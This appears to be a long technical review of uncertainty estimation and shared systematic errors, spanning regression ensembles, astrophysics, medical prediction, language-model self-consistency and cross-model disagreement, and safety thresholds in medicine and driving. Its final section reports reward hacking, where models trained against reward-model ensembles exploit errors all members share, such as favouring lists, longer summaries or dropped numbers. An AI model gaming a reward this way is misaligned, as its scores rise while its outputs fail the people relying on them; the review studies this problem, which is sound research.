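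Large networks often fail the third condition because they have more parameters than data points. For MACE-MPA-0, a network trained on materials from across the periodic table, Perez and colleagues kept the weights fixed and fitted a linear correction to the network's remaining energy errors, using the 256 numbers with which it describes each atom. They fitted the correction on half of a large materials database and tested it on the other half, where 1% of the energies fell outside the bounds.

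That figure is less impressive than it seems because MACE-MPA-0 was trained on this database. The test therefore measured how well the method bounds errors on the network's own training data. Errors on new materials could be larger, and the bounds may not grow with them. The tungsten results are better evidence for the method because they include properties of a different kind from the training data.

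### A shared error in the mass of a black hole

Astronomers often know how noisy their data are. Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When precision exceeds fidelity*, used this knowledge to look for a systematic error in estimates of a black hole's mass. The black hole lies at the centre of the galaxy NGC 4697, and its gravity affects how fast the surrounding gas orbits. They had two observations from the ALMA radio telescope, one sharper than the other, and five models of how the galaxy's stars are distributed. They derived the distribution from images of the stars in two of the models and from the motion of the gas in the other three.

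The five models' mass estimates typically differed by about 20% to 26% within each group, depending on the observation, while the posterior of a single model had a width of only 1% to 13%. Weighting the models by how well they explained the combined data would have given one model 99.6% of the weight and hidden the disagreement. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues instead gave the models in each group equal weight.

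But all five models also assumed that the gas gets exponentially fainter away from the centre. If that is wrong, the mismatch between simulated and real data is the same for every model, and each model's mass estimate shifts by roughly its sensitivity times the mismatch. If two models have sensitivities of 0.9 and 1.1 and the mismatch is 2, their estimates shift by 1.8 and 2.2. The average shift is 2, but each model's shift differs from that average by only 0.2. If the sensitivities were equal, the shared error would not affect the spread of the estimates.

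Yantovski-Barth and colleagues replaced the exponential profile in each model with a free pixel-by-pixel brightness map and kept everything else fixed. They estimated the mismatch as the difference between the new and old simulated data. They then used 512 posterior draws to calculate each model's sensitivity, which is the covariance between the mass and the simulated data. Multiplying the mismatch by the sensitivity gives the shift in the mass.

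A free map also fits some of the noise, which would produce a shift even if the exponential profile were right. They therefore generated 200 artificial datasets from each original model, added noise of about the known size, repeated the procedure and subtracted the average shift. This step separates systematic error from noise, and it requires a good estimate of how large the noise is.

For the blurrier observation, the three models without images overestimated the mass by 22% to 66%, which was 2.5 to 4.7 standard deviations from what noise alone produced. The shifts for the two image-based models were negligible. After correction, the spread among the three models fell from about 26% to 8%, and each gave a mass consistent with its own estimate from the sharper observation. This consistency is the most convincing part of the result because the sharper observation provided an independent check.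 The largest correction is the least certain, because a diagnostic suggested that the linear approximation might not hold for that model.

The method can examine a component of the model only if someone suspects it is wrong. All five models represented the gas as moving in circles in a thin disc. If that is wrong, the corrected masses all contain the resulting error.

Held-out data would not necessarily have exposed the original error either. The gas responds to the combined mass of the stars and the black hole, so in the blurrier observation a model could shift mass from one to the other with little effect on its predictions. The flexible star models compensated for the wrong brightness profile this way, which improved the fit but biased the mass estimate. A model can therefore predict new observations well and still have a large systematic error in the quantity scientists want to know.

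### What physicists call systematic

Yantovski-Barth and colleagues used both observations and the three models without images to estimate a mass of about 95 million suns, with a statistical uncertainty of about 5% and a systematic uncertainty of about 20%. Physicists commonly report these two error bars, but the systematic one here is only the spread among the three models, not an estimate of bias.

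In Haußmann and colleagues' May 2026 taxonomy, statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and systematic uncertainty does not. They classify the error that remains because no model in the class is right as "systematic epistemic uncertainty", along with the uncertainty from a detector that has drifted since training. They leave the category of statistical aleatoric uncertainty empty because randomness in individual outcomes does not shrink with more data. For example, as physicists count more radioactive decays, the error bar on the decay rate shrinks, but the time of the next decay remains just as unpredictable.

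Approximation error therefore counts as systematic in the physicists' scheme, but estimation bias does not. If a network flattens a sharp peak after training on 500 points, and does so every time it is retrained on 500 points, the error is systematic in the sense of bias. But if training on 50,000 points would restore the peak, the physicists' scheme counts the same error as statistical. A physicist who asks for a model's systematic uncertainty and a statistician who asks for its bias may therefore want different numbers.

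### Noisy data such as medical records

Medical records lack most of what makes systematic error easy to separate from noise in chemistry. Suppose a hospital's model gives every patient in some group a 50% risk of complications. The true risk may be 50% for each patient, or it may be 90% for half of them and 10% for the other half, with something in the record that distinguishes the two halves. Doctors can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions to find out which is true.

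The closest substitute is a pair of patients with identical records. If the true risk is 50% for everyone, the outcomes of such pairs will match half the time. If the records separate patients with a 90% risk from those with a 10% risk, the outcomes will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Half the mismatch rate estimates the noise variance, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The squared error of the 50% forecast averages 0.25 in both cases, so the remaining 0.16 in the second is error that a better model could remove. Exact matches are rare in detailed records, so the hospital has to pair patients who are merely similar, which again requires the smoothness assumption.

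Matching patients on their records can't show whether a feature missing from those records would explain differences in outcome. If a genetic variant separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones and nobody tested for it, pairs with identical records will have the same outcome only half the time. That variation counts as noise given the record, although a blood test might remove it. Matching also can't detect errors in the recorded outcomes. If doctors routinely miss a condition in one group of patients, the recorded outcomes within pairs will agree and the model will learn the wrong risk.

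In a hospital, as in chemistry, better predictions may be possible even when the aleatoric estimate is high. But unlike a chemist, a hospital can't attribute the whole estimate to model error.

The regression method of Swinburne and Perez does not carry over to noisy data, because it would treat every random fluctuation as a flaw in the model. Suppose the true relationship is a line through the origin with a slope of 2, and 1,000 measurements at x = 1 have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.016, but the slopes that reproduce individual measurements would range from about 0.4 to 3.6, and more data would widen that range. With yes-or-no outcomes, reproducing each patient's outcome exactly would mean predicting a risk of 0 or 100%.

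Refitting a suspect component of the model is more promising. For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted risk also determines the amount of noise, so a hospital doesn't need to know the noise level separately. It can simulate outcomes from its current model, refit one component, such as the effect of age, more flexibly, and measure how much the fit improves by chance. If the same refit improved the fit clearly more on the real outcomes, that would show that the model misrepresents the effect of age. If it didn't, the remaining variation could still be either chance or a pattern that the more flexible component cannot represent.

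## Whether disagreement can reveal an error that models share

Someone who asks a language model a question usually has nothing to check the answer against, so developers often ask the model again and see whether the answer changes. This measures disagreement, and disagreement among the members of a regression ensemble doesn't include any error they share. Comparing answers from different companies' models might reveal an error that one model repeats, because another company's model may not make the same mistake.

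### Asking the same model again

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The temperature setting controls how much the answers vary. Self-consistency means drawing several answers and keeping the most common one. The share of answers that match it serves as a confidence score.

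Comparing the exact text of sampled answers works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but the same free-text answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers that imply each other and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" six times, "It's Canberra" twice and "Sydney" twice. The entropy is 1.37 bits if each wording is counted separately and 0.72 bits if answers are grouped by meaning. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero, the same as for ten answers of "Canberra".

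Researchers disagree on which kind of uncertainty this spread measures. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, treat it as aleatoric. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, say that a model reflects epistemic uncertainty when it spreads its probability over many candidate names. Both readings are defensible. The samples all come from one predicted distribution, so the ensemble formula would put their entropy in the aleatoric term. But Australia has only one capital, so the true noise is zero and any spread must come from the model's ignorance, as with the noise-free molecular energies. (If the question is "Name a city in Australia", the spread need not reflect ignorance at all.)

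### Errors that come back every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that sampling cannot expose. They took a model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question and drew 15 more answers at a moderate temperature. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched its meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, other errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly and so made up a growing share of the total.

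They scored detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The second result follows almost entirely from the definition. A self-consistent error has a semantic entropy of about zero, which can at best tie with the entropy of a right answer. If 90% of right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.45. Methods that don't depend on resampling give more informative scores. A small network trained on the model's internal activations for labelled right and wrong answers scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the rest. Self-consistent errors are therefore harder to detect in general, but the model's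 activations contain some information about them.

Huang and colleagues connect such errors to post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They asked five models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers to which the model gave an average word probability of at least 95%. These confident errors rose from 0.2–0.5% of all questions to 2.5–9.3%. The researchers attribute the increase to a common training method that always rewards a wider gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, whether or not the model knows the fact.

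When ten new samples were drawn for each confident error, 68.4% of the errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. Self-consistency was barely better than chance at separating 500 confident errors from 500 equally confident right answers, with reported AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516.

Those two scores may be unreliable. If 32% of the errors changed on resampling and right answers never did, the AUROC would be about 0.66. The reported scores are lower, so either the right answers also varied a lot or the test mostly used errors already known to persist. In the same results table, self-consistency catches 95% of Mistral's errors and wrongly flags only 8% of right answers. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.87, so the detection rates and the reported AUROC can't both be right. The persistence rates are better evidence, and they fit what Tan and colleagues found.

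In a larger audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, sampling each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Agreement still predicted correctness to some extent, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate does not by itself make the remaining mistakes vary.

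Changing how a question is presented can expose some errors that resampling can't. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Part of its consistency had come from a preference for certain option letters. The sample is small, but the test is easy to run and needs no answer key.

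### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can run with or without it on the same weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to a problem match. For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, four of those six are identical, and the other two differ from them and from each other, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 40%.

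Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. In the larger model it rose from 30% to 49% on one mathematics benchmark. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems with two or more wrong answers differed between modes. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that a model often got wrong in both modes, and reasoning concentrated the errors in all nine cases with enough data.

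Reasoning did little net harm to majority voting, because voting has less to fix when a model is usually right. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on the main benchmark both with and without reasoning. Reasoning left fewer errors, but those errors looked more certain, which makes them harder to detect with uncertainty estimates. In the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer went from indicating a correct answer to indicating a wrong one.

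A model's repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model often picks that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used separate runs to estimate how often a model picks each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers and 59% to 78% on open-ended competition mathematics. For five open-weight models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. The results for the two groups may differ because the people who queried GPT-4.1 wrote their own prompts.

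So most questions have a particular wrong answer that each independent draw is likely to give. This error acts like bias in regression, and drawing more samples will not reveal it.

### Asking a different model

Hamidieh and colleagues proposed comparing a model's answers with those of models from other companies. A similarity score between 0 and 1 measures how close two answers are in meaning, and three formulas follow:

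aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to other models' answers is only 0.40. The aleatoric estimate is 0.05, the total is 0.60 and the epistemic estimate is the difference, 0.55. A confident error that the other models don't make therefore gets a high epistemic estimate. If the other models make the same error, the cross-model similarity is also about 0.95 and the epistemic estimate is about zero.

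That weakness is explicit in the derivation, which begins with the distance between a model and an ideal model that gives the true distribution of answers. Since nobody has the ideal model, Hamidieh and colleagues replace it with the average of the available models and assume that this average is correct. Bayesian estimates of excess risk similarly substitute the posterior for the truth.

The tests covered ten tasks and used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. For a fair comparison, each score used ten answers, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The total score had a higher average AUROC than the single-model spread on every task. The largest gain, 0.15, was on questions that require combining several facts. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the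 5% of answers with the least spread, wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic estimates than right ones, so the method catches some confident errors.

Measuring disagreement between models works best when a question has one right answer. Good summaries of the same article can differ, so disagreement between them often doesn't indicate an error. A model that is right when the others are wrong will also get a high uncertainty score. The gains were small on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but common misconceptions are also the mistakes one would most expect models to share.

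*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. This requires only one answer and a single pass through the second model. For a one-word answer, the score is 1 divided by the second model's probability for that word, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 1.1 and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score's mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

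The results on TriviaQA were mixed. Scoring Llama-3-8B's answers with its own probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.885, while scoring them with Qwen-7B gave 0.772. The best MMLU result, a rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90, came from using a model with 72% accuracy to check one with 56% accuracy. The checker's higher accuracy seems to explain that gain, although Gorbett and Jana found no significant link between the accuracy gap and the AUROC across all their MMLU pairs.

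Tan and colleagues also support using a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the Llama model is five times larger and may have answered many of the questions correctly, so the figure doesn't show how often two models make the same error when both are wrong. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to their detector for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to about 0.84 with second models of 3 billion parameters and to about 0.87 with those of over 70 billion. At both sizes, a second model from a different family helped only slightly more than one from the same family.

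### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but two accurate models also tended to share errors even if their makers and architectures differed.

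Errors in the answer key could explain part of this agreement. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the correct option, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error. Key errors are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because nearly every pair of models on both leaderboards, including pairs of weak models, agreed more often than expected by chance.

Later studies also found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models from Anthropic, using the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions in the first pair, 10 of 14 in the second and 6 of 12 in the third. Chance would have given 27% to 38%. These samples are tiny, and the third result was not statistically significant. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports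 that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, ran such votes on a much larger scale. Every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models voted on three benchmarks, and the vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of cases. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. This is strong evidence against expecting a vote to correct errors, but weaker evidence against using disagreement as a warning. When two weak models outvote a strong one, the answer can get worse, but the disagreement still flags the question.

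*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines questions that every model gets wrong, where no method of choosing among their answers can help. In a study of 67 models, these made up 5.2% of a mathematics benchmark. On each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models was right, but random guessing would almost always produce the same result. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question is about one in three million. With that many models, at least one nearly always disagrees with the rest, so a warning triggered by any disagreement would cover most hard questions without showing which answer was right.

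### What a second model can add

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If both are wrong, they necessarily agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 10%, it gives:

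| Correlation | Errors both models make | First model's errors that disagreement exposes | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

If the correlation between two models' errors is 0.3, halving the second model's error rate would reduce their shared errors from 37 to about 25. If its error rate stayed the same, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.16 to achieve the same reduction.

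Adding more models may not help much. Suppose all models share a misconception that causes 60 of each model's 100 errors, and the other 40 are independent. Disagreement with a second model reveals about 38 of the first model's errors, and a third model reveals one or two more. The remaining 60 stay hidden however many models are added. The pairwise correlation here is about 0.57, but other patterns of error with the same pairwise correlation would leave fewer questions that all the models get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* makes the general point that correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together.

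Gorbett and colleagues measured how much errors overlapped among 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true. They mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%). On average, disagreement with the second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

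They also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. They asked two models to judge "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". These claims contradict each other, so if both models accept both, they must share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and such contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false.

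The remaining shared errors are consistent, meaning that both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. This looks exactly like two models agreeing on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers can't distinguish the two cases, because swapping which claim is true would leave every recorded answer the same. Contradictions can therefore give a lower bound on the share of agreed answers that are wrong, but an upper bound requires labels or further assumptions.

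Labelled examples of shared errors do help to detect new ones. A detector trained on such examples reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. A detector that used both models' activations did no better than the better of the two detectors that used one model's. The labelled data, rather than the comparison between models, therefore made it possible to locate the shared errors, as with the error predictors for regression.

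### How far the parallel with regression goes

Repeated answers from one language model correspond to draws from a single ensemble member's predicted distribution, not to extra members. Before post-training, a language model resembles a network whose variance head has learned from the network's errors. It has been trained on log loss, a proper scoring rule, so it tends to spread its probability across answers when it hasn't learned a fact. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after. The spread of answers no longer reflected the error, much as when a regression network's predicted variance collapses.

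Models from different companies are like the members of an ensemble, except that they differ in much more than their random seeds. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over imagined retrainings, so it depends on what changes between them. Suppose one company's model would predict 10 every time the company retrained it, and the truth is 12. If four other companies' models predict 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 12, the average of all five is 11. Comparing the first model with that average reveals half of its error, but not the other half, which is the error of the average itself. Disagreement between models can therefore reveal one model's systematic error, but only the part that the other models don't share.

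The parallel is weaker in how errors combine. Averaging regression models that err in opposite directions cancels the errors and can produce a better number than any member predicted, whereas a vote can only return an answer that some model gave. How strongly agreement suggests a correct answer also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, and two random wrong choices among four options match a third of the time, but two models that independently invent an obscure person's birthplace will rarely name the same town. Agreement on a town is much stronger evidence of a correct answer than agreement on "yes", unless both models learned the town from the same mistaken source.

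## What uncertainty estimates can support in safety-critical prediction

Hospitals and carmakers usually apply a threshold to uncertainty estimates. The system handles a case alone if the estimate is low and passes it to a person if it is high. This rule can catch only errors that come with a high estimate.

### What a threshold catches

Suppose a rule sends a case to a human when the epistemic variance exceeds 0.05. The ensemble of five networks from the earlier examples, which predicts 10, has an epistemic variance of 0.02, so the system keeps the case, whether the true mean is 10 or 12. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would send both cases to a human, so no threshold on this number can separate them. A rule on total variance, here with a threshold of 1, does better in one situation:

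| Situation | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Epistemic rule | Total rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean 10, little noise | 0.02 | 0.27 | system decides | system decides |
| True mean 12, bias has leaked into the noise estimate | 0.02 | 4.29 | system decides | human decides |
| True mean 12, networks fit every training point | 0.02 | about 0.02 | system decides | system decides |
| True mean 12, no training data nearby | 0.02 | 0.27 | system decides | system decides |
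| True mean 10, noise variance 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | system decides | human decides |

The last row shows the drawback of the total rule, which also sends the reviewer cases in which the model is right and the outcome is random.

A total variance large enough to trigger a review can still understate the danger. Suppose any outcome above 11.5 is harmful. A total variance of 4.29 around a prediction of 10 implies a 23% chance of harm. If the true mean is 12 and the noise variance is 0.25, the real chance is 84%. The 23% estimate is too low because it treats outcomes above and below 10 as equally likely, when the prediction itself is too low. With no training data nearby, the ensemble would put the chance at 0.2%.

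The split also affects where people collect data. Suppose a laboratory can take new measurements in only one of two regions. In region A the networks underfit, with an aleatoric estimate of 4.27 and an epistemic estimate of 0.02. In region B they are unbiased, with an epistemic estimate of 0.2. If the laboratory chooses the region with the higher epistemic estimate, it will measure in B, where better knowledge could remove about 0.2 of the squared error, rather than in A, where it could remove about 4. Without new data or a better model, the estimates for A won't change, so the laboratory will make the same choice next time. If region A is a group of patients, the model makes their outcomes look inherently unpredictable, which discourages further study. A few repeated measurements in A would expose the mistake, because their variance would be about 0.25, not 4.27.

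### A car between two lanes

Variance can be a poor guide to action even when it is exactly right. Suppose that in the fork example from Kato and colleagues, half of all drivers pass 3 metres to the left of a barrier and half pass 3 metres to the right, with a variance of 0.04 within each group. A model restricted to a single Gaussian learns a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.04. A car that follows the mean hits the barrier, but the epistemic estimate is about zero because every retrained copy learns the same mean and variance.

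Log loss reveals this problem because it scores the whole distribution, and here the excess risk is about 2.9 bits. The excess risk under squared loss is zero, because the drivers' true average position is 0, with a variance of 9.04, and the predicted mean has no bias.

A rule that hands over control when total variance is high would give control to the driver, who could easily choose a lane. But engineers who relied on the label "aleatoric" would wrongly conclude that they could not improve the model. A model that predicted a distribution with two peaks would have the same variance and would show that the middle of the road is the one place to avoid.

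### Errors that medical models share

There is little direct evidence from high-stakes fields because few studies there measure bias by retraining models on fresh data. The closest substitute is to compare uncertainty estimates with errors that several models share, or that cluster at one site or under one condition.

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, pooled 92,092 images of skin lesions from 18 sources. They trained classifiers with five uncertainty methods to recognise malignant lesions and tested them on about 5,920 images. With a deep ensemble, sending the most uncertain 20% of images to a clinician cut the error rate on the rest from 7.4% to 2.5%. The system's errors fell from about 440 to about 120, so nearly three quarters of them were in the images sent to the clinician. Images were selected by the entropy of the ensemble's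 average prediction, which measures total uncertainty, so the result is not evidence for the epistemic part.

For each method, Koole and colleagues also counted how many of the other four misclassified each image. Entropy rose with this count but dipped on the images that all four got wrong, where overconfidence was greatest. They conclude that a rule based on entropy lets through the cases that models fail on most consistently. That may be slightly too strong, since entropy could still be higher on these images than on easy ones. All five methods also used the same pretrained network, which probably made their errors more alike.

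Uncertainty did reveal a problem with images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital, which have a white background, while those from the other sources have a black one. Every method had its lowest accuracy and highest average entropy on this hospital's images. The deep ensemble was right on 72% of them and the next-best method on 63%. Changing the background to black on 16 images lowered the entropy, but that is too few images to measure any effect on accuracy.

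A different shortcut seems to have lowered uncertainty. Almost all the non-malignant images with very low entropy contained a measurement marker a clinician had placed beside the lesion. The models may have learned to associate the marker with non-malignant lesions, in which case they could confidently misclassify a malignant lesion that has a marker beside it. Koole and colleagues noticed this pattern by eye and did not measure how often it occurs.

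Shortcuts can have opposite effects on disagreement between networks, and an experiment on handwritten digits suggests why. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, added colour cues that revealed the correct class, trained ensembles of three networks, and tested them on a digit absent from the training data. When the cue had coloured the whole training image, the networks made confident but conflicting predictions. When the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, they disagreed less, and later in training they began to agree again. Disagreement can therefore expose a shortcut, but not if all the networks come to rely on it in the same way.

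Uncertainty estimates have a similar limit in medical imaging. Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, trained networks to outline 126 anatomical structures. Disagreement among five networks, each trained on a different selection of scans, detected failed outlines with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% caught 75% to 81% of the failures. But in two tests, disagreement did not detect 75 and 88 structures that the networks had missed entirely, because the networks agree when none of them draws an outline.

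The members of an ensemble may share fewer errors if they are different programs. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined several programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Flagging the most uncertain 35% of outlines caught about 92% of failures. For every 100 outlines, a clinician would check 35 and find about 15 failures and 20 false alarms. The higher catch rate may come from the variety of programs or from checking more cases.

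Ensembles are more clearly useful when image quality changes. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), artificially corrupting brain scans raised disagreement among three networks by 23% to 31% but barely changed a single network's confidence. The networks still tended to miss tumour tissue without warning, with 1.6 to 2.5 false negatives and 0.3 to 1.1 false positives per case.

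Good overall accuracy does not guarantee that a threshold on epistemic uncertainty will work. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* compared three networks that predicted deaths from prostate cancer about equally well, all with nearly perfect calibration. Excluding cases with high epistemic estimates improved accuracy for the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process but not for the other two. A hospital therefore needs to directly test its rule for referring cases with high epistemic estimates, preferably on patients from elsewhere. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, which covers radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, lists the lack of such an external test as a key limitation of its results.

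### Five detectors and a stop sign

Weather affects every camera-based detector at once, which makes it a good test of shared errors. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They ran 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction, then another 1,056 under harsher conditions. Five object detectors scored each camera image for the presence of the sign. To pass, their average score had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. The average score of one detector, YOLOv8, fell as the fog thickened, and the standard deviation of its scores rose in dense fog and darkness.

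The standard deviation across detectors does not reveal a sign that all of them miss, because the method sets any score below 0.20 to zero. If two detectors give 0.9 and three miss the sign, the mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.44. If all five miss it, both are zero, so the disagreement is as low as when all five are certain the sign is there. In a test, a mean of zero reveals the miss because the testers know there is a sign. On a real road, it could also mean that there is no sign. All five detectors were also trained on the same image collection, which may make shared misses more likely. An up-to-date map could warn of a sign that all five miss.

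On less extreme inputs, uncertainty correlates only weakly with error. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.33 for deep ensembles. A linear relation of that strength explains about 11% of the variation in error. This may be enough to help decide which predictions to check first, but it isn't enough to establish that a particular prediction is safe.

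### After the case reaches a human

Referring a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who judged written cases online. Withholding the AI's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from inaccurate ones, but the clinicians then missed more conditions than with no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition.

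Referral can also treat groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps, because uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. But if the models share an error about a group and are confident in it, that group's cases rarely reach a human reviewer.

### Reward models and the search for shared errors

In a hospital, a shared error does harm only as often as affected patients arrive. Training an AI system against a flawed model is worse, because training steers the system toward outputs that exploit the flaws. For example, developers train a reward model on human preferences to score another model's outputs, then train that other model to get high scores. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the output doesn't improve. Developers hoped that ensembles of reward models would prevent this,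 because an output that exploits one reward model's error might get low scores from the rest.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this hope in *Helping or Herding?*, using language models that are small by current standards. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On a summarisation task, they used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare that pick with an ordinary output. The pick won 90% of the time when they used an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when they used a single reward model.

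Some reward hacking remained in every ensemble. After models were trained for helpfulness, about half of their answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, but this penalty has no effect when the members' scores agree.

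Later work explains why adding members does not help. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, studied the standard training objective, whose solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that, as an ensemble grows, the result approaches what training on the reward models' shared average would give, and any bias in that average remains.

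Suppose a model is equally likely to give a good answer, with a true reward of 1, or a bad one, with a true reward of 0. With accurate rewards and λ = 1, training reduces the bad answer's probability to 27%. If every reward model overrates the bad answer by 2, however many reward models there are, training raises that probability to 73%. With λ = 0.2, which allows more optimisation, the bad answer's probability reaches 99.3%.

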